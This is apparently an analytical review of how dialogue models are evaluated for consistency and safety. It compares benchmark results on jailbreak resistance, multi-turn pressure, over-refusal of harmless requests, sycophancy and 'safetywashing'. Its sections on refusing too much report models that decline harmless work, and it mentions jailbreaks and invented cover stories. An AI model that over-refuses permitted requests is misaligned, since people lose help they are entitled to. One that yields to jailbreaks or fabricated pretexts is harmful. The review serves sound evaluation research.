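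These tests need no answer key, so they are easy to run on any subject, but a model can pass by making a mistake and then judging it correct. Mancoridis and Hitzig looked for signs of this in medicine, using errors that clinicians had confirmed. Models with higher self-consistency tended to repeat more of these errors, even after controlling for accuracy on medical exam questions. In their regression, a 0.2 increase in self-consistency was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating an error.

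I would treat this as a warning rather than an established pattern. It is based on a comparison of only ten models, and within a single model, self-consistency didn't predict which concepts caused errors. The relationship also became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one test, in which a model supports an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A general tendency to say yes could also produce high self-consistency, and they acknowledge that they haven't fully separated that tendency from self-consistency.

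### Holding a right answer under pressure

A designer can measure resistance to pressure by asking a model questions, selecting those it answers correctly, and having a simulated user object to each of those answers. If the model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and keeps 60 of those answers after the user objects, it has kept 75% of its correct answers.

A model that never changed its answers would score 100% on this measure, but it would also keep its 20 wrong answers after a user had correctly explained the mistake. The designer should therefore also run the test on the wrong answers, with a user who is right, and report how many the model corrects. MT-Bench-101 has separate tasks for the two situations.

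### Is a stable answer more likely to be right?

If a model knows something, we might expect its answer to stay the same after small changes in the conversation. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) tested this by adding a sentence before each question that was on the same topic but didn't affect the answer. For example, an arithmetic question about visitors to Buckingham Palace began with "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend."

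They collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 with added sentences. Their measure, cross-contextual consistency or C3, is

C3 = 1 − D(answers without the added sentences, answers with them),

where D is a distance between the two sets of answers, from 0 (the same mix of answers) to 1.

The table compares C3 with three other signs that an answer might be right: agreement among repeated answers, agreement across paraphrases, and the model's stated confidence. Each figure is the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, averaged over 16 models. Guessing would give 0.5.

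| Test | C3 | Repeated answers | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (facts in long answers) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
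| MMLU (school statistics) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 came first on all six tests, but its lead over repeating the question was between 0.015 and 0.079. Paraphrasing did slightly worse than repetition every time. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because language models sometimes change a question's meaning when they reword it. The models' stated confidence was almost useless.

C3's advantage was larger when the researchers compared the scores with actual accuracy. On SimpleQA, where the models were often wrong, the average gap between score and accuracy was 0.17 for C3 and 0.39 for repeated answers. Models frequently gave the same wrong answer when an identical prompt was repeated, but adding an irrelevant sentence was sometimes enough to change it.

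C3 compares two sets of answers as a whole, so it doesn't measure whether a model repeats the same answer. If a model says half the time that February 1900 had 28 days and half the time that it had 29, both with and without an added sentence, its C3 is close to 1 even though it often contradicts itself. A consistently wrong answer also gets a high C3. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of such questions in school statistics, where models kept to the same misconceptions whatever came before the question.

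### Recognising a contradiction and avoiding one

Most of the measures so far evaluate the model's own answers. In three of DialogBench's five consistency tasks (emotion detection, relation classification and natural language inference), the model instead has to interpret what the speakers in a dialogue say.

Emotion detection is least related to consistent replies. A model can recognise that someone is annoyed about a late parcel and still tell them first that it has a sister and later that it is an only child. Working out that two speakers are colleagues may help a model keep a suitable tone, but it doesn't test whether the model does. Natural language inference is most closely related, because some of its questions require the model to recognise a contradiction, but the model only has to choose a label, so it has no opportunity to contradict itself.

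The case for using such tasks is that a model may need to recognise contradictions to avoid producing them. A model that can't tell that "I have a sister" conflicts with "I'm an only child" has no obvious way to catch the same problem in its own replies. Welleck and colleagues showed that recognition can at least help. They used a model trained on their sentence pairs to check a chatbot's possible replies, and ranked those that contradicted its persona lower. In tests designed to elicit contradictions about what the chatbot owned, the share of top-ranked replies that were contradictory fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. In live conversations, the rate of contradictions estimated from people's judgements fell from 25% to 16%, although each estimate was uncertain by 6 to 8 percentage points.

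Nie and colleagues tried the same method with their DECODE detector and the chatbot BlenderBot. They used contexts in which BlenderBot had often contradicted itself before, so the contradiction rates are higher than in normal use.

| Replies chosen by random sampling | Contradictions according to the detector (%) | Contradictions according to people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the detector | 29.0 | 31.8 |
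| With the detector choosing among 40 replies | 1.1 | 25.6 |

The detector helped, but far less than its own scores suggested. It chose replies in which it detected no contradiction, yet people still found contradictions in about a quarter of them. Developers who optimise a model against an automatic contradiction score could overestimate the model's consistency in the same way.

Both experiments show that recognising contradictions is useful when a system applies it to its replies, and *MoCoRP* (2025) still describes the two datasets as resources for improving dialogue consistency. But in each experiment the detector and the chatbot were separate models, so the results don't establish whether a chatbot that recognises contradictions well also makes fewer of them. The tests by Mancoridis and Hitzig use the same model in both roles and show that it can produce something acceptable and then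 misjudge it. However, they test how a model applies concepts, not whether it remembers what was said in a conversation.

Even if a model must be able to recognise contradictions to stay consistent, that ability may not be enough. A model could identify every contradiction in a short dialogue and still forget its own statement forty turns later. A low recognition score would then be more informative than a high one, unless the model scored low because it failed to name an option, as some of the models Ou and colleagues tested probably did.

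Researchers could test how well recognising contradictions predicts avoiding them by having a few dozen models hold long conversations and asking people to count each model's contradictions. They could then show every model the same pairs of statements from these conversations and ask which pairs contradict each other. If the models that recognised the most contradictions also made the fewest, designers could use the recognition task, which is easier to run, with some confidence. If the correlation were weak, they would have to test the model's own replies.

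## What do tasks labelled safety test?

In some tasks labelled safety, a model judges text that somebody else wrote, while in others an evaluator judges what the model writes. The tasks also cover very different faults, including helping with something dangerous, insulting people, treating groups unfairly, and refusing to help with anything, which makes a model useless rather than unsafe.

DialogBench's only safety task, offensive detection, has models judge other people's remarks. *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) has 11,435 multiple-choice questions on subjects from physical health to crime. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tests models with harmful requests, while XSTest and OR-Bench check whether models refuse harmless ones. BBQ tests whether models rely on stereotypes, and *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores conversations of three to ten turns.

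| Behaviour | Benchmark | Scoring rule | A model that could pass and still be unsafe or useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising offensive text | DialogBench's offensive detection | Share of dialogues labelled correctly | Labels insults correctly and writes them on request |
| Answering questions about safety | SafetyBench | Share of questions answered correctly | Knows how to recognise a scam and will write one for a user |
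| Declining harmful requests | SG-Bench's direct requests | Share of replies that a classifier marks as harmful (lower is better) | Declines everything |
| Answering harmless requests | XSTest, OR-Bench | Share of harmless requests declined (lower is better) | Answers everything, including requests for bomb recipes |
| Avoiding biased conclusions | BBQ | Whether answers rely on stereotypes, with and without enough information to decide | Picks neutral answers but writes colder job references for women |
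| Staying safe over many turns | SafeDialBench | Lowest mark for any turn, from 1 to 10 | Gives a polite warning every time and never any help |

### Labelling an insult and writing one

Suppose someone greets a late colleague with "Nice of you to turn up, genius." To label this as offensive, a model has to recognise sarcasm, but it doesn't have to reply to the colleague. A model that does this correctly might still write something much crueller when a user asks for a birthday toast that will humiliate a brother. Another model might mistake the greeting for a friendly one and yet never write anything unkind, because it was trained to be polite rather than to classify other people's remarks.

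Results from older models suggest that a model's score on safety questions can be a poor guide to whether it will write harmful replies. On SafetyBench's English questions about offensiveness, Llama-2-13B-chat scored 48.4%, slightly below the 49.5% expected from guessing. Yet when Mou and colleagues sent it harmful requests, a classifier marked only 0.42% of its replies as harmful. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 75.1% on the same offensiveness questions, but Mou and colleagues used it to write harmful replies for their test, giving it the first sentence of each reply to continue.

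The comparison is loose because the harmful requests also covered topics like misinformation and privacy, and nobody measured how often text-davinci-003 would have complied without help. Llama-2-13B's score also rose to 59.9% when the prompt included five worked examples, so the task format accounted for part of its difficulty. Still, a designer who used offensive detection to choose the safer of these two models would probably have chosen the wrong one.

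Models sometimes mislabel text because they confuse describing prejudice with expressing it. Zhang and colleagues read GPT-4's wrong answers in the unfairness and bias category and found that it commonly labelled objective descriptions of discrimination as biased. A model that made this mistake while moderating a website might remove complaints by the people it was supposed to protect. The same confusion might make a chat model avoid the subject of discrimination, but its labels don't show whether it would.

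Labelling accuracy directly measures how well a model works as a moderator. It also matters when a system writes several replies and has a model choose the safest. DialogBench uses it as a proxy for the safety of a conversation partner, which requires evidence that models that label well also behave well. Researchers could test this, as they could for contradictions, by comparing how accurately models label insults with how many insults they write. Simulated users would have to provoke the models, because cooperative users may elicit almost no insults, as in ABC-Eval.

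### Choosing a safe reply and giving one

Mou and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on the same 1,442 harmful requests. They sent the models each request both unaltered and as jailbreaks, which are versions designed to get past a model's refusals. They also prepared two replies to each request, one that declined and one that helped. In one test, the models were told to put harmlessness first and had to choose the better reply. In another, they had to label each reply as safe or unsafe.

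The table gives failure rates for six of the 13 models. A failure is a harmful reply in the first two columns of figures and a wrong or missing answer in the last two, where guessing would fail 50% of the time.

| Model | Direct requests (%) | Jailbreaks (%) | Choosing a reply (%) | Labelling a reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.00 | 0.02 | 4.30 | 7.66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00 | 13.56 | 6.45 | 15.11 |
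| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.00 | 23.58 | 20.53 | 10.64 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.28 | 11.75 | 56.24 | 26.66 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.08 | 7.37 | 66.08 | 42.96 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2.70 | 47.07 | 15.39 | 40.43 |

Direct requests hardly separated the models, since none of the 13 failed more than 2.7% of the time. Jailbreaks separated them much better, but ranked them differently from the multiple-choice questions. Llama-3-8B resisted jailbreaks better than any other model except Claude, but was the worst at choosing a reply. Across the published figures for all 13 models, jailbreak failures have a rank correlation of −0.15 with failures at choosing a reply and 0.38 with failures at labelling. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

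Llama-3-8B did worse than guessing, so it must have favoured the harmful replies, perhaps because a detailed answer looked "better" than a refusal. When Mou and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, its failure rate fell from 66% to 23%, so it could evidently tell most of the replies apart once the examples showed what the task required. But GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate rose from 6% to 25% when worked examples were added.

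Llama-2-13B had a different problem: it sometimes refused to choose an answer. It failed 31.62% of the multiple-choice questions, and refusals made up 13.87 percentage points of that. Such caution would have helped it on the direct requests, but here it counted as failure. Mou and colleagues suggest that developers have designed safety training around replies to users and haven't prepared models for labelling or multiple choice.

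Zhang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about multiple-choice questions. They took 70 difficult Chinese questions from SafetyBench and turned each into two ordinary messages. For a question about keeping food from drying out in the microwave, one message listed the possible solutions and asked which were good, while the other just asked what to do. The researchers then judged the safety of six models' replies by hand. The models' multiple-choice scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of safe replies to the first kind of message and 0.91 with the share for the second. (These are Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves instead of the ranks.)

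The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A user with dry food wants safe advice, so the model mainly needs to know which methods are safe, as it does for the multiple-choice question. But a user who wants malware is asking for harm, and a model that knows this still has to decline. The correlation of 0.99 is also unsurprising, since the message that lists the solutions is almost the same as the multiple-choice question, reworded.

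Even a high correlation doesn't mean that the scores are interchangeable. Baichuan-chat-13B answered only 22.9% of the 70 questions correctly, but gave safe replies to 75.7% of the open messages. Zhang and colleagues explain that models often avoid a bad idea when nobody mentions it, and argue that multiple-choice questions therefore reveal hidden risks. Their point is fair if users propose dangerous plans and ask for approval, but matters less if they only ask open questions.

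The figures show that a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. All these models are now out of date, so the figures can't show how closely the two kinds of test agree for current ones.

### Refusing too much

A model that declines everything scores well on a test that only measures whether it declines harmful requests. Tests of over-refusal correct for this by checking whether the model also declines harmless requests, such as "How do I shoot a wedding in low light?" *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier work on over-refusal, including OR-Bench, counts unnecessary refusals of single requests.

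Imagine that Model A declines 99% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones that look suspicious. Model B declines 95% and 3%. On harmful requests alone, A looks better by four points. Now suppose both models receive 10,000 suspicious-looking requests, of which 500 are harmful and 9,500 are harmless:

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests declined |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 5,700 |
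| Model B | 25 | 285 |

Choosing A prevents 20 harmful answers but adds 5,415 refusals, or about 270 for every harmful answer prevented. This trade-off might be reasonable if the harmful requests were about biological weapons, but it would be hard to justify if they were for rude limericks. Averaging the two rates would hide the trade-off, and a designer who did so would also need to know how common harmful requests are. The harmless requests in such tests look unusually suspicious, so a model that refuses 60% of them doesn't necessarily refuse 60% of ordinary requests.

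A refusal rate also does not measure how useful the other replies are. A model that answered the wedding question with three paragraphs about firearm safety would not have refused, but its reply would not help the photographer.

### When the user explains

People often respond to a refusal by explaining what they want. Zheng and colleagues built the CarryOnBench benchmark to test whether models then become more useful. They took 398 requests that look harmful and gave each one an innocent purpose. For example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, and later explains that the question is for a marketing course.

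The researchers planned what kind of message the user would send at each turn, such as an explanation, a complaint or just "I see, okay", and a language model wrote the words. This produced 5,970 conversations with each user's purpose fixed in advance. To measure usefulness, the team made a checklist for each request, averaging 18 pieces of harmless information that would serve the user's purpose. The score for a conversation is

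usefulness = (checklist items covered in at least one reply) / (all checklist items).

A separate LLM judge rated the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5, and replies rated 4 or more counted as harmful. The table gives results for five of the 14 models. "Purpose given at once" means the user stated the innocent purpose in the first message and received a single reply.

| Model | Usefulness: first reply (%) | Purpose given at once (%) | Conversation with explanations (%) | Conversation without explanations (%) | Harmful first reply (%) | Any harmful reply, with explanations (%) |
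|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 28.5 | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 42.8 | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5 | 25.2 | 52.5 | 15.3 | 5.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 52.1 | 57.4 | 31.4 | 18.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 75.2 | 49.6 | 9.4 | 65.0 |

GPT-5.4's usefulness doubled when it was given the purpose from the start, so it clearly had much of the missing information. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had withheld information because they misread the user's intent. That is probably part of the reason, but a model that hadn't been told about the marketing course also had less information about what to include.

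Thirteen of the 14 models covered more of the checklist in a conversation with explanations than in a single reply to a user who gave the purpose at once. Several replies have room for more items than one, so this doesn't necessarily mean that gradual explanation works better. Conversations without explanations are a better comparison, and usefulness rose much less in them.

How much of the checklist a reply covered depended heavily on what the user wrote. When the user explained why they were asking, replies covered 16.4 percentage points more than the model's average reply. When the user only objected to the model's caution, replies covered 7.1 points less than average and were no less harmful. A frustrated user with a good reason for asking could therefore get less help than a calm one.

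Explanations also led to more harmful replies, though the increase varied widely between models. The share of conversations with a harmful reply rose by about four percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by almost 56 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some increase is expected because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to write something harmful. But the models faced the same planned conversations, so length alone can't explain why Qwen's increase was so much larger than Claude's. Conversations that began with a refusal ended up about as harmful, on average, as those that began with a helpful reply.

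Zheng and colleagues also calculate a recovery rate, the gain in usefulness divided by the usefulness of the reply when the purpose is given at once. For GPT-OSS-120B, this is (52.5 − 10.5) / 25.2, or about 166%, the highest of any model. GPT-5.4 gets only 54%, even though its conversations were more useful in the end. The measure favours models whose first replies contain little useful information, and Zheng and colleagues advise reading it alongside the absolute gains.

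The simulated users always have an innocent purpose, so a model that believed every explanation could score very well for usefulness. But a real user can make up a marketing course to justify a request. The usefulness scores therefore cannot be interpreted without the harmfulness ratings.

### Staying safe over many turns

In SafeDialBench, users try to lead models into unsafe replies over the course of a conversation. The benchmark has 4,053 dialogues in English and Chinese, covering fairness, legality, morality, aggression, ethics and privacy. An LLM judge gives separate marks for three abilities:

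- identifying a risk in the conversation
- handling unsafe material responsibly
- keeping to a safe position under continued pressure or misleading arguments

Each mark is from 1 to 10. Cao and colleagues use the lowest mark for any turn as the mark for the whole dialogue, as MT-Bench-101 does, and for the same reason.

In DialogBench the model labels a remark, but here the judge looks for signs in the model's own reply that it has identified the risk, so a correct label alone doesn't earn the mark. A model that identified a risk and steered the conversation elsewhere without mentioning it might still lose marks.

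The three marks may not represent three separate abilities. The judge gives them together after reading the same conversation, so its assessment of one ability could affect its marks for the others. For aggression, Mistral-7B received 6.73 for identifying risks and 6.71 for consistency, and the two marks were similarly close for several other small models. These models' marks for handling unsafe material were almost a point higher, either because they handled risks better than they identified them or because the judge scored handling more leniently. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the two judges, agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, but overall agreement doesn't show that it can distinguish the three abilities.

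SafeDialBench also limits how far a model's errors can build up over a conversation. Cao and colleagues supply the earlier turns from their own dataset, including the assistant's replies, instead of using the model's own. This makes comparisons fairer because every model responds to the same history. But if a model would have made a small concession in the second turn and a larger one in the fifth, the dataset's reply replaces the first concession, so it can't lead to the second.

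### What developers measured in late 2026

AI companies publish system cards, reports on how they tested a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) mainly reports a safe completion rate, the share of cases in which neither the model's reply nor its actions violate the company's policies. This differs from a refusal rate because a model can earn credit by answering only the safe part of a request. An empty reply would also count as safe, so OpenAI compares the rate with helpfulness on legitimate requests. It reports that Astra improved on earlier models in both respects, with fewer unnecessary refusals and fewer excessive or judgmental caveats.

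The requests are based on real conversations that were difficult for existing models. OpenAI moved to harder cases because models already scored too high on its older tests to show much improvement. The failure rates therefore don't estimate how often Astra is unsafe in ordinary use.

Other tests cover situations that a single request can't reproduce. In some conversations about self-harm and violence, the user's intention is clear only from the conversation as a whole. Separate tests for users under 18 include emotional reliance and eating disorders. OpenAI also tests models that can take actions through other software. A model that made a fraudulent payment and then wrote "I can't help with fraud" would fail this kind of test, even though it would pass a test of only its final reply.

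To measure resistance to jailbreaks over several turns, OpenAI counts a model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. A model's score can only stay the same or fall as n increases, so readers need to know n to interpret the score.

Anthropic's list overlaps with OpenAI's. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic summarises results on single harmful requests, refusal of benign requests, behaviour over several turns, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 section by section. That card covers safeguards and harmlessness separately from the safety of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software.

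OpenAI and Anthropic both test whether models decline harmful requests, answer harmless ones and stay safe over many turns. Anthropic's summary also includes bias. OpenAI's main safety tests score the model's own behaviour rather than how well it labels other people's text. DialogBench's safety score leaves out nearly everything these tests measure.

The companies' results are still hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no protocol that covers several aspects of safety and that evaluators apply consistently to the leading models. Organisations differ in the requests they use, the number of attempts they allow and how they judge the replies. A safe completion rate for Astra and a harmless response rate for Opus 5 could differ for any of these reasons.

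Users also deal with the safeguards that surround a model in a product. OpenAI ran its main safety tests without these extra safeguards to see how the model itself behaves. The safeguards can also block harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 still stop some benign or borderline cybersecurity work. If they block a security researcher's request that the model would have answered, an over-refusal test of the model alone would miss it.

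## Do tasks with the same label agree, and do different labels separate?

Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy to assume that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy to assume that they measure different things because their names differ. Models' scores can help reveal both mistakes. Weak correlation between tasks with the same label suggests the first, and strong correlation between tasks with different labels suggests the second.

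### A matrix of qualities and methods

In Campbell and Fiske's design, the researcher correlates every test with every other. Here is the resulting matrix, with invented correlations, for two qualities (which they called traits) and two formats:

| | Consistency, multiple choice | Consistency, LLM judge | Correctness, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, LLM judge | 0.70 | | |
| Correctness, multiple choice | 0.45 | 0.25 | |
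| Correctness, LLM judge | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Tests of the same quality in different formats correlate at 0.70 and 0.75. These correlations are high, so the tests converge, and they are higher than the other four, so the two qualities separate. Tests of different qualities correlate at 0.45 and 0.40 when they share a format, but only at 0.25 and 0.20 when they don't. This modest gap is a method effect. If 0.70 and 0.75 were swapped with 0.45 and 0.40, a model's rank would depend more on the test's format than on the quality it measures.

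DialogBench can't fill in such a matrix because all its tasks are multiple-choice. Most other suites also lack the necessary combinations, so researchers have to look for similar patterns in benchmarks that different teams designed for different purposes.

### Fifty-six benchmarks, fifty-three models

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label, which produced four capability labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety labels, such as refusal and bias. They then dropped four benchmarks because the best model was barely ahead of the median one, and another four because they mainly measured whether models used the required answer format. One of the latter four asked for a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as "west north", and 47 models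 got all 52 wrong.

For the remaining 48 benchmarks, the team calculated the rank correlation of every pair and compared the averages for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels. They also analysed individual answers on 37 benchmarks, using a standard model from educational testing:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the ability of the language model and b is the difficulty of the question. A model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly.

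For each pair of benchmarks, the team fitted this formula twice, once with a single ability per language model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid a fifth of the answers and tested how well each version predicted which of them were right. They measured this by the probability that a right answer had a higher predicted chance of being right than a wrong one. If separate abilities hardly improve the predictions, one ability describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

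| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same capability label (all labels) | 0.012 |
| Same safety label (all labels) | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

None of the benchmarks includes a multi-turn conversation, and none is labelled coherence or consistency. The study therefore provides direct evidence about safety and some kinds of correctness, but only indirect evidence about the other two dimensions.

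### Which labels held up

Safety benchmarks with the same label often did not agree. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower than that of capability benchmarks with the same label. For refusal, bias and safety detection, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

Safety detection, the recognition of harmful text, is the label closest to DialogBench's offensive detection. The label covers a test of rude website comments, a test of content moderation and SG-Bench's test of labelling replies to harmful requests. A model could be good at spotting rudeness and bad at recognising a dangerous reply, which could explain why the tests agree only weakly. A reader who sees only "safety detection: 80%" wouldn't know which ability was measured.

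Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those with the same label agreed well, but those with different labels agreed just as well. With summarization left out, the difference in average agreement between the two groups was zero to two decimal places. The scores therefore give no evidence that knowledge and reasoning benchmarks measure separate abilities. Models that were better at one kind of test were generally better at the other, even though people can distinguish recalling a capital city from solving a logic puzzle.

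Summarization did separate from the other capability labels, but this could be an effect of the scoring method rather than the capability. The label had only two benchmarks, and they were the only ones scored with ROUGE-2, which is based on the word pairs that a summary shares with a reference summary.

Refusal and over-refusal also separated. Both were scored so that higher is better, and their average correlation was −0.42, so models that declined more harmful requests tended to decline more harmless ones too. A shared scorer can't easily explain this, because several benchmarks supplied both kinds of request and used the same judge for both, which would normally raise the correlation.

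Refusal and over-refusal are less clearly two abilities. A single tendency to decline requests would raise one score and lower the other. The large gain of 0.062 in the table doesn't show that they are separate, because a formula with one ability can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before comparing them with capability benchmarks, but they don't mention doing so here. But the correlation of −0.42 is far from −1, so some models managed the trade-off better than others, and a designer needs both scores to find them.

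### Shared labels and shared formats

Desai and colleagues then tested whether benchmarks agree because they share a format. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they fitted a regression that predicted each pair's correlation from whether the two shared a label and whether they shared a format (multiple choice, short answers checked against a key, or free text scored by an LLM judge). The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they grouped the formats into just two categories, judged and not judged, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the label effect disappeared.

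However, format and label almost coincide for refusal, which weakens the comparison. According to the study's own lists, all the judged benchmarks test refusal, and the only refusal benchmark that isn't judged is SG-Bench's multiple-choice test. That test did group with other multiple-choice benchmarks and not with refusal, but it is a single case, and it asks models to choose between two replies, which is a different task from declining a request.

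The results for bias are better evidence, because several bias benchmarks have separate scores for gender and race. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark correlated much more strongly than gender scores or race scores from different benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.72 between the correlations. If the scores measured gender bias and racial bias, a model's score for either should be similar across benchmarks, but the scores evidently depended far more on the benchmark's design than on the group tested.

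Eight of nine main results held when the team separately analyzed the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. The gap between capability and safety labels was larger among the newer models (0.38, against 0.21 for the older ones). However, the newer group includes many small models, and its Claude and Grok models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

### A bias test that tracks reasoning

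The same correlations can suggest that a particular benchmark has the wrong label. Desai and colleagues calculate a relabelling statistic for this:

R = (average |ρ| with benchmarks that have the proposed label) − (average |ρ| with other benchmarks that have the current label).

The bars mean that the sign of each correlation is ignored. Suppose a bias test correlates at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with three reasoning tests, and at 0.4 and −0.2 with two other bias tests. The average is 0.6 for the reasoning tests and 0.3 for the bias tests, so R = 0.3, and the test correlates more strongly with reasoning than with bias.

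For accuracy on BBQ, R was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The options are John, Maria and the correct answer, "not answerable". A model that relies on a stereotype might choose John, but so might one that doesn't notice that the information is missing. Other BBQ questions include the necessary information, so a model can answer them by reading carefully.

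The result matters because developers use BBQ accuracy to report on bias. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ was the only bias benchmark from their collection in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A new model could score higher because it relies less on stereotypes, comprehends text better, or both.

The evidence shows that BBQ accuracy tracks general capability. It can't show which part of general capability, because reasoning and knowledge benchmarks didn't separate, so I wouldn't go as far as calling BBQ a reasoning test.

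The team found a similar result (R = 0.14) for DecodingTrust-Fair, a fairness test in which models predict whether people earn more than $50,000 from details such as education, race and gender. It correlated more strongly with knowledge than with bias, but the correlation with knowledge was negative. A model that knows more about existing inequality may make more unequal predictions and so get a worse fairness score. This result is weaker evidence than the one for BBQ because the team chose to test DecodingTrust-Fair after seeing its correlations with knowledge in the same data, whereas earlier research had suggested the connection between BBQ and reasoning.

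OR-Bench served as a check that the method doesn't relabel everything. Its over-refusal score was much closer to scores on other over-refusal tests than to any capability label, with R between −0.62 and −0.52.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had already found that many safety scores rise with general capability. They tested 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and combined each model's standardised scores into a weighted sum, with weights chosen to make the models differ as much as possible. This sum captured about 71% of the variation across the twelve benchmarks. They then calculated the rank correlation between the sum and each safety score, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

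| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, enough information | Answering from the facts given | 0.77 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resisting attempts to get harmful replies | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
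| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. About half the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues warn that a developer could train a larger model, score higher on these safety benchmarks and present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

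ETHICS tests whether a model recognises a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why scores rise with capability on ETHICS but not on the other two, but they advise designers to measure the correlation instead of relying on such arguments. Offensive detection in DialogBench is also a recognition task, so its scores might also rise with capability.

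The two rows for BBQ complicate the finding by Desai and colleagues, who averaged accuracy over ambiguous questions and questions with enough information to answer. The connection with reasoning may come mainly from the second kind, which BBQ's designers included for comparison. Reporting the ambiguous questions separately would probably be more useful than relabelling the whole benchmark.

Sometimes the formula alone determines whether a score correlates with capability. Ren and colleagues scored calibration in two ways on the same questions. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure of only calibration error had one of 0.20.

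A model's Brier score improves with accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always assigns its answer a 60% chance of being right, while another is right 90% of the time and always assigns 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their expected Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, where lower is better.

A safety test that correlates strongly with capability can still be valid, because more capable models may really make fewer dangerous mistakes, and users benefit from that whatever the cause. But the test adds little to what capability benchmarks already measure. The same is true when the correlation is strongly negative. On WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, models score lower the more they know, and the correlations with capability are between −0.81 and −0.88. WMDP is therefore largely a capability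 test with the scale reversed, although Ren and colleagues consider it unlikely to be used for safetywashing.

### Separating scale from ability

If large models do better at everything, all benchmark scores will correlate, even when the tests measure different abilities. Similarly, among children aged five to twelve, those with bigger feet tend to read better, because older children have bigger feet and more reading practice.

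Factor analysis is a way to look for a few hidden abilities behind many scores. It treats each score as a weighted sum of these abilities, or factors, plus an error that belongs to that test alone:

score = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + … + error.

A loading shows how strongly a test depends on a factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to HELM's results for 29 models on 27 tasks. Three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, together explained 82% of the variation.

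Some tasks didn't load on the factor their labels suggested. BBQ loaded on reasoning at 1.01, higher than the mathematics problems in GSM8K, which loaded at 0.96. (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors are correlated.) CivilComments, in which models identify toxic comments, loaded on the same factor at 0.83. So did TruthfulQA, at 1.03, although one of the researchers had classified it beforehand as a test of knowledge. Two tests of deductive reasoning loaded only weakly on reasoning.

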